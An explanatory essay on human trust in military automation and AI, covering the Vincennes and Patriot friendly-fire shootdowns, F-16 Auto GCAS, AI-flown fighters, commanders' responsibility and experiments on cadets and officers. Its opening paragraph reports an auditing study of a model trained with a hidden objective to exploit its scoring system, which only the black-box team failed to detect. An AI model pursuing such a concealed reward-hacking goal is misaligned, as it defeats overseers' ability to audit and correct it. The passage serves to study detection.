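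In a more practical test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, using interpretability tools, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

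This is a good argument for letting an armed force's engineers examine a model and its training data before they approve it, although a commercial supplier may refuse them access. But the teams knew they were looking for a planted flaw. Engineers who examined a targeting model and found nothing would not know whether it was sound or they had missed something.

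## What air-defence crews and fighter pilots did with automation

Most people in the experiments on automation and explanations had little at stake. Air-defence crews have had minutes or less to decide whether to fire, and after some of their worst mistakes, investigators could compare what the machines recorded with what the crews believed. Fighter pilots are a more encouraging case, since many came to accept a system that takes the controls from them.

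### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft, display them to the crew and guide missiles. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the engagement almost second by second from the ship's data tapes.

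The airliner took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. Under standing orders, American crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner got that label before anyone had evidence about it.

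Warships question aircraft by radio with a system called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. About three minutes after the airliner took off, the sailor responsible for identification looked at a separate IFF display and saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14. Aegis had recorded only the ordinary code that the airliner was transmitting. The operator had to adjust the separate display's range by hand and had set it on the airfield, so the display may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

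Another crew member tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on a large screen. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles, but waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. By then, some operators believed the aircraft was descending towards them. The table compares the altitudes Aegis recorded with those individual operators later remembered.

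| Local time | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitude an operator remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:22 | 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10:24 | 12 | about 12,000 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |

Other members of the same crew were reading out the correct altitude in their radio warnings to the aircraft, first 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 10,000. The airliner never answered. Investigators noted that American ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

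Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, about seven minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft. Two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned airway.

### Why the crew believed the aircraft was descending

The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude in real time. Small readouts at individual consoles showed it, including one directly in front of the officer advising Rogers on air threats. That officer did not check his readout. He relied on the spoken reports of sailors he knew, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

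Medical experts advising the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced that an attack is under way reject information that does not fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was using for the same aircraft. The number 4474 went to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

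The tapes partly support this account. They show that somebody on the *Vincennes* briefly selected track 4474 in the last two minutes, when its speed was 448 knots. Two operators later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, while Aegis had recorded it at about 380. But the mix-up cannot explain everything, because the false F-14 report came before it, and nobody reconciled the reported descent with the altitude on the consoles.

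Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the decision, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its airway, both of which were wrong.

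The radar and its tracking worked, but parts of the display were badly designed. The crew relied too little on the main system's data and too much on one misleading reading and one another's reports, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. The clearest case of deference to automation may have been on the *Sides*, whose captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The Naval History and Heritage Command recounts that he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information than he did.

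The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that after the inquiry the Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, but disciplined nobody. Better displays would have helped Rogers with the aircraft's altitude but not with identifying its type. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify aircraft types, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

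### Two aircraft that Patriot classified as missiles

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results as icons on the crew's screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like Patriot's. The battery sent the aircraft an IFF query and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, believing it was self-defence, and killed both men in the Tornado.

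American investigators blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British summary spread the blame more widely, finding that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology, and without equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

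The crew had two indications of a missile, the computer's classification and the lack of an IFF reply. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either, so the missing reply did little to rule out the mistake the computer had made. An officer who treated the two as independent evidence would have been much too confident that the target was a missile.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes the sequence. The battery had kept its launchers on standby to prevent an unwanted launch. When the missile track appeared, headquarters ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The track was probably false, perhaps because nearby Patriot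 radars were interfering with one another, and the interceptors homed in on White's aircraft.

If that account is right, the two crews relied on the system in different ways. The crew that fired on the Tornado accepted the system's classification and decided to fire. The second crew apparently did not intend to fire at that moment, and misjudged what the system would do when they changed its settings. Telling them to be more sceptical of its classifications would not have corrected that mistake.

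### Why a rare error mattered

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

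That ratio matters because even a rare error can make many missile reports false. Suppose Patriot had one chance per sortie to mistake an aircraft for a missile, and did so once in 10,000 times. It would then report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so only about 69% of its missile reports would be right. If it made the mistake once in 1,000 times, there would be 41 false reports, and only 18% would be right. In fact there were far more chances for error than sorties, because about 60 Patriot units could each observe many flights. The Board put the possible observations in the millions.

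The Board identified three shortfalls. The military IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Only this third shortfall concerns reliance on automation, and it was mostly due to how the Army had designed the crew's job.

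John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns. He argued that automation had turned them from controllers into supervisors, but that they had not received the training supervisors need. Army instruction favoured rote drills over judgement, and Hawley wrote that crews learned to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question" (quoted in Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). In his view, a system that requires human approval is in practice fully automatic if the people giving it are poorly trained.

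A 2003 Army briefing supports Hawley on training. The Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had deteriorated (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Still, even a well-trained crew might have fired if it was on its own, had a minute to decide and the aircraft's transponder was silent. Hawley convincingly explains why crews seldom questioned the system, but he doesn't show how many of the shootdowns better training would have prevented.

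### Do the Army and Navy differ because of training?

In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and her colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show how organisations can create automation bias. Both systems can identify aircraft automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without human input unless somebody stops them. But the Army and Navy ran them differently. A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors took part in identifying a contact, and they could identify it by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode.

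Although the technology is similar, the comparison is a weak natural experiment because the services also faced different threats. A ballistic missile leaves a Patriot crew very little time, and the Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation. The Army may have chosen automatic fire because of its mission and then kept it when the mission changed.

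Kahn and colleagues' evidence for the Navy's scepticism about machines includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. The manual is therefore not evidence of how that crew trained, and the Navy may have written some of its warnings in response to the accident. Sailors following the manual were also to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned in a similar way.

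The study also overstates how well Aegis did in 1988, reporting that it identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. The inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the altitude, speed and IFF code correctly, but Crowe was clear that it could not identify the type of aircraft. The crew overlooked evidence of an airliner, but they did not overrule an identification by Aegis.

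The accidents also don't show that one service's approach was safer. The study compares two Patriot shootdowns with one by an Aegis ship, and does not adjust for how often each system was in use or how many friendly aircraft were nearby. In December 2024, a month after the study was published, the USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser run under the Navy's approach, mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected.

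Organisation and training seem to explain some of the difference in how crews used the two systems, since the manuals gave crews different instructions. But CSET's comparison does not show that they explain the accidents, and CSET itself accepts that neither approach removes the risk. A better test would give trained crews the same simulated raid under both sets of procedures, with far more friendly aircraft than missiles, and count the missiles that got through and the friendly aircraft the crews shot down.

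### Why F-16 pilots accepted automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, can take control of an F-16 without the pilot's approval. Like other run-time monitors, it waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible. Then it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control. In the few seconds before it takes over, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other, meeting at the moment it does. The pilot can override the system.

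Engineers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. An unwanted pull-up during a low attack could itself be dangerous. In a 2016 case study, Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, Nhut Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on few needless activations, a recovery manoeuvre like the one they would have flown themselves, and training that let them see the system work.

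The researchers then surveyed 142 operational pilots in one study, published in 2016, and found that trust was linked to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. These pilots were a much more relevant sample than the students in most trust experiments. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether, for example, good experiences raised trust or trusting pilots remembered their experiences more favourably.

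Ho, Lyons and colleagues also interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service, and published first-year results in 2017. Pilots generally accepted the system, but many kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. False activations did not destroy their trust, partly because pilots tended to blame faulty hardware instead of the system's basic method. Reports of pilots it had saved increased their trust. Pilots also said an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. If pilots had treated each activation as proof of bad flying, they would have had a reason to switch the system off or hide the activation.

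The recorded saves were unusually persuasive evidence because in some cases there was little doubt that the pilot would have crashed without Auto GCAS. In May 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover. The Air Force later released the cockpit video. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots.

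In a 2017 comparison, less experienced pilots trusted the system about as much as experienced ones did, but scored higher on a measure of potential for complacency. Some interviews suggested that the converging arrowheads might change how pilots flew, for example if pilots began using them to judge how low they could go. Engineers designed the system as a last resort, so its record would be a poor guide to its safety if pilots came to use it as a routine aid. However, the questionnaires and interviews measured attitudes and could not show whether pilots took more risks.

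The experience of these pilots may not apply to software that identifies targets, because its users often find out late, or never, whether it was right. A pilot can understand the principle of Auto GCAS and usually knows at once whether an activation was needed. A false activation usually causes only an unwanted climb.

### Measuring trust in AI-flown fighters

In 2019 DARPA began Air Combat Evolution, a programme that aimed to let AI handle dogfighting while the pilot managed the wider battle. It tried to measure pilots' trust in the AI while the AI was flying the aircraft. In August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The software had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no fighter would have in real combat.

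For early trust experiments, the University of Iowa fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors that recorded the physiological responses of a pilot in the back seat. This pilot had to concentrate on battle-management tasks while the AI appeared to fly the aircraft, but a safety pilot in front was actually carrying out the AI's instructions by hand. This let researchers study reactions to an AI under real acceleration without giving it the controls. The signals were ambiguous, however, because a violent turn can also raise a pilot's heart rate.

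AI agents first flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft flew close-range manoeuvres against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots and could disengage the AI if it exceeded set limits. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. It also reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. These results concern how the AI flew within the test limits. DARPA did not disclose who won the dogfights, and does not seem to have published detailed results on whether pilots' trust matched the AI's performance.

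In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew for about an hour in the X-62A under AI control. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight could show him how well the AI manoeuvred the aircraft, but not how well it would distinguish an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

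## What makes officers accept or reject advice from AI

Kendall may have come away from his hour in the X-62A persuaded that its software flew well, but the question remained of who should answer if such software fired at the wrong aircraft. In war, the commander is usually held responsible. Some people therefore object to commanders relying on opaque systems at all, however well those systems perform. They object partly on ethical and legal grounds, and partly because they doubt how well anyone can predict what a machine will do. Experiments on cadets and officers cannot resolve this objection, but they give some idea of what leads military people to accept or reject AI.

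### The commander's objection

The argument has three premises:

1. A commander answers for the outcome of an attack.
2. To answer for it, the commander must be able to foresee what the people and machines carrying it out will do.
3. Nobody can foresee what an opaque system will do.

If all three are true, a commander cannot properly answer for an attack that depends on an opaque system, and would be right to refuse to use such a system.

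US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Criminal law is narrower. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, commanders are guilty of their troops' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. Software cannot commit a crime, so if it labelled a farm truck as a missile launcher, a court would look at the commander's own conduct, including whether the commander did what was feasible to verify the target.

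The words "should have known" support the second premise because they tie guilt to what a commander could have foreseen. The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar idea in 2007 to argue that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a war crime committed by a weapon that chose its own targets, because the officer who sent it could not control its choices and its programmers could not predict them. With decision-support software, a person approves each target, but this answers Sparrow's objection only if that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

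### How much a commander has to foresee

An artillery officer cannot foresee where each shell will land, but test firings show how widely shells scatter at a given range, and the officer is responsible for the decision to fire close to a village. The second premise is therefore reasonable if it requires commanders to foresee roughly how often things will go wrong and how badly, but too strict if it requires them to foresee every error.

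The third premise then looks too strong, because testers can measure how often an opaque system errs. If tests show that software mislabels 2% of farm trucks as launchers, a commander can expect about 20 false labels in a district with 1,000 farm trucks. If the errors are independent, the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30.

But suppose that every error in the test involved a truck carrying irrigation pipes, and that such trucks made up 2% of the total. In a district where half the trucks carry pipes, the same software will produce about 500 false labels. Gunners know what makes shells scatter more widely, such as wind and worn barrels, but with an opaque network, perhaps nobody knows that pipes cause errors until the software reaches that district.

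As a partial remedy, Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, wanted all information from a machine to come with a "confidence factor", according to Breaking Defense (2019). An accurate figure would help commanders foresee errors in individual images. In the example of the pipes, the figure might well be inaccurate, because the software could assign the same confidence to a pipe as to a launch tube.

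The objection therefore applies to software whose errors nobody has measured in conditions like those of the attack, including software that engineers can read but have never tested. It is much weaker against well-tested software doing a stable task.

### Are soldiers easier to foresee?

A common reply is that human minds are opaque too. A sergeant may recognise a launcher at a glance without being able to explain how, and no commander can inspect the sergeant's brain. Commanders still answer for their troops, so on this view opacity does not rule out responsibility. People also make many errors, and Coffman said that when the Army has human gunners scan for targets, "they don't pick up 100 percent". The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* adds that human operators suffer from bias and stress, and vary between individuals and units.

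Defenders of the objection can answer that soldiers share their commander's training, and that a commander can question and punish them. Of these, shared training does the most to make soldiers predictable. A commander who has searched for vehicles through fog knows roughly which mistakes a tired spotter will make, and can plan for them. This knowledge is imperfect, and the experiments on medical diagnosis found that people overestimate how well they understand one another's decisions. But it is still more useful to the commander than an average error rate for a neural network that may fail on a clear day.

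Questioning an adviser helps if the answers can change the commander's mind. A spotter may admit to seeing only a long shape under a net, which the commander can weigh against other reports. People often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, but here the commander mainly needs to know what the spotter saw and how clearly. A language model can answer such questions too, though its account may not match how it reached its answer. Questioning also takes time, and on the *Vincennes* the captain got sincere answers that were wrong.

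Punishment gives soldiers a reason to be careful, and it gives victims and the public someone to hold to account. It does little to help a commander foresee honest mistakes, which armed forces often leave unpunished. Punishment does not deter software, but engineers can correct every copy of a program after one error, while an army cannot correct all its soldiers this way. The engineers then need to test the corrected version.

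The difference between soldiers and opaque software is one of degree. Commanders usually know more about how their soldiers will fail than about how software will. They could narrow the gap by learning how the software fails, for example by training with it in conditions chosen to make it fail.

### Why ground controllers preferred crewed aircraft

Drone crews are a useful test of that answer because they have military training, can talk to troops by radio and can be punished. If those things were enough, troops on the ground should have been content to have their drones overhead.

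In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned about 450 American ground controllers and observers, the troops who direct air strikes and artillery fire. They reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 that these troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board, particularly when friendly forces were under fire. In a 2018 follow-up, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, they separated confidence, the belief that a drone can do the mission, from trust, by which they meant willingness to use one. They could not determine how much confidence it takes to produce trust.

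Experience made less difference than expected. On average, only 20% of the strikes that respondents had directed involved drones. Those with a higher share were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Personal contact with crews seemed to matter more. Controllers had met the crew beforehand for 12% of missions with crewed aircraft and 6% of those with drones. Controllers who had more contact than average with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones, though this difference also fell short of statistical significance.

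Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks that the people quoted may have had little experience with drones and so held a skewed view of drone pilots. A later War on the Rocks article added that data from 2014 and 2015 were a poor basis for recommendations in 2018, because drone crews had been earning other forces' trust since then. Macdonald and Schneider accepted that their survey was a snapshot. They had also found respondents through other respondents, so the sample may not represent all controllers.

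The think tank CNAS (2018) pointed out a practical reason for the preference, which Macdonald and Schneider had also identified. A drone's camera gives its crew a narrow "soda straw" view, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around. This is a good reason to prefer a crewed aircraft when friendly and enemy troops are close together. The survey therefore does not show that troops reject machines irrationally, though it suggests that shared training and accountability were not enough to win their trust.

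### Blame can push officers either way

Responsibility for an outcome could make officers more careful with AI. In a civilian experiment published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors with automation when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy. But the effect on officers depends heavily on what an inquiry would blame them for.

An officer with nothing else to go on should follow advice when its chance of being right exceeds F / (F + R), where F is the harm done by wrongly following it and R is the harm done by wrongly rejecting it. If F is nine times R, the threshold is 90%. If officers who follow approved software into a mistake get only a third of the blame that the harm deserves, while those who wrongly overrule it get all of it, the threshold for an officer who wants to avoid blame falls to 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. That officer will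 follow software that is right 80% of the time, even though rejecting its advice would do less harm on average.

If superiors instead blame officers twice as harshly for relying on a machine that errs, the threshold rises to about 95%, and officers will reject software that is right 93% of the time. Either attitude could produce errors that more training in AI would not correct.

An article in War on the Rocks makes a related complaint about procurement. It argues that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust, they will probably ask for explainable systems and human approval, and that investing in these would do more to ensure that somebody can take the blame than to help the people who fight. This is a prediction, from an article concerned with buying systems that work in combat. None of the experiments described below varied who would be blamed.

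### A little knowledge of AI and the willingness to take advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

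Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", which had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

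They also scored people's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and amount of use. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to overrate both AI and their own understanding of it, and people with a lot to know when to question it. As predicted, the estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from AI rose from 20% at the lowest level of background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest level.

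The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall. The published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At 0.9 the coefficients give about 19%, which is close to where the curve began. The sample also had very few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The curve counts people who corrected an error together with people who gave up a right answer, so it measures willingness to take advice rather than automation bias. The share of changes that were improvements comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who did badly in practice, that share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

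Other factors mattered about as much as background. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time after advice from AI, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. How well the algorithm had been tested made little difference to people with little general trust in AI, but mattered more to those with more trust. People followed a well-tested human adviser more readily than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

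### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Members of the public do not identify aircraft for a living. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, therefore ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier rounds, where careful observers could work out the right answer themselves, the results were:

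| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with advice from AI | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right or, in the paper's term, "algorithm aversion" | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. A second analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. Cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (plausible range 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The uncertainty is considerable, but the ranges do not overlap.

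Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of answers) than when it had not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Neither factor had a significant effect on civilians in this comparison. Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates of change about twice as high, so the difference between conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

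Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, which is more than the experiment can show. It had nine equally likely conditions, four with right advice, four with wrong advice and one with none, so every adviser was right about half the time, including the "extensively tested" ones. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but in this experiment testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

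### What the "aversion" figures leave out

The figures for algorithm aversion were nearly identical for cadets and civilians, but they seem to include people who agreed with the advice from the start. They therefore do not show that the two groups were equally reluctant to accept correct advice.

The totals in the table apparently cover every easier round with advice from AI, whether or not the person disagreed with it. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, or 3,510 in all, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions. That makes about 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 524, compared with 516 in the table.

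The advice was right in about half of those rounds, roughly 800 for civilians and 260 for cadets. If every round counted as "aversion" were a rejection, both groups would have rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. It is much more likely that many people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. A group that got every first answer right would score about 50% for aversion, the highest score possible.

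The figures therefore cannot show how often either group rejected correct advice, or that aversion was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of AI from people's confidence in their own first answers. A fair comparison would count only the rounds in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

The figures for wrong advice have a similar gap, but this one probably makes the cadets look worse. People can change to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The cadets therefore probably had more right first answers, yet they changed fewer of them to wrong ones.

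### Did training make the difference?

The researchers did not train anyone or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the study as evidence about training. They compared cadets with civilians, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were American, 72% were men, and they took the survey in 2025 for a small course credit. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, when fewer people had used a chatbot. The adjusted analysis did not account for country, and it could not separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of answering in 2025.

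The researchers argue that the three years should not matter, because recognising an aircraft's shape does not depend on current technology. That is true of the task, but people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice may well have changed in that time.

The analysis also gives little evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They scored almost twice as high as civilians on AI knowledge, but background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from civilians. Military training, motivation or practice at visual recognition might explain the gap equally well. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". An academy could find out whether the course works by giving it to a random half of its cadets and testing everyone before the other half takes it.

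The cadets' attitudes fit a more careful approach. They were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting but also to worry about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans.

### What senior officers want from a system

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Unlike cadets, the participants had already commanded people. In a conjoint experiment, people rate a series of imaginary products whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

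The officers read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied: the type of platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of friendly troops saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it. Each officer rated nine versions from strong distrust to strong trust. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers who gave usable answers. The table gives some of the effects on a scale from 0 to 1.

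| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

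On the original five-point scale, civilian deaths had an effect of about 1.2 points, and maximum precision had an effect of less than half a point. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. Neither the type of platform nor adoption by China or Russia made a clear difference. Officers did not trust systems significantly more under international regulation than under American regulation, although some said in their comments that international regulation mattered to them.

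Those comments echo the commander's objection. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", and so was apparently willing to accept the lack of an accountable person if the system was accurate enough. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko also found weak statistical evidence that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it somewhat more, and suggests that such approval may shield commanders from blame.

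The experiment cannot show how much opacity matters to officers, because none of the nine features concerned whether anyone could explain the system's decisions. Officers also learned how many civilians had died, which a commander does not know when deciding whether to use a system. The scenario described a technology used in battle, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. Officers did not have to accept or reject any advice.

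Younger people may weigh these features differently. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training at civilian universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. This makes it harder to assume that future officers will be more cautious than present ones, though it does not contradict the West Point study, which compared cadets with civilians.

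### Approving systems they do not trust

In October 2023, the same month as the conjoint experiment, Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two war colleges, in which officers rated their trust in a technology and their support for it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) describes four versions, in which AI helped with either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

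Compared with that fifth group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight. Support was highest for battlefield decisions under machine oversight, about 6.5% above the fifth group, and in that version officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it.

Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace a form of warfare that goes against their preferences because the Army and Navy are building their plans around it. That is possible, but the ratings do not show why officers answered as they did. An officer might also expect a system to make mistakes and still prefer it to fighting without it, which would be reasonable if the alternative is slower and no more accurate.

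Rivalry with other countries may partly explain officers' trust in AI. Officers who believed that foreign adoption of AI compels the United States to follow tended to trust it more. But in the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a technology did not clearly change their trust in it. Perhaps officers who already favour AI are more inclined to believe the United States must keep up, or perhaps one line in an imaginary scenario is too little to change a view held for years.

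## How armed forces decide to field machine learning

Officers can accept or reject a system's advice only after other people have bought, tested and approved the system. In the United States, those people work under rules that call for confidence in a system before it is used, and since January 2026 they have also been under orders to field AI much faster.

### From requirement to use

The process begins with a written requirement. A requirement for a radio can specify a range and a battery life. For software that finds missile launchers, the nearest equivalent is an accuracy on a stated set of images, so whoever picks the images largely decides what the requirement means.

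Procurement officers then write a contract. If it gives the government no access to the model's weights or training data, military engineers can later test only the outputs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which contract terms had worked for testing or data rights. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, contracts often leave the Pentagon without the right to train AI on data from its own operations.

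The developers then test the system, and ordinary troops test it after them in realistic conditions. The results apply to one version and lose much of their value if the system is retrained. Lawyers also review each new weapon under the law of war. They can judge a bomb by its measured accuracy and blast, but for opaque software they have to rely on the testers' error rates, so poor testing also weakens the legal review.

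The system then needs an authority to operate, a certificate that it is secure enough for a military network. War on the Rocks reports that getting one can take 12 to 18 months, while developers of language models release new versions every few months. The certificate concerns security, so a certified model may still confuse trucks with launchers. Finally, units train their operators, who may ignore the system if they do not trust it.

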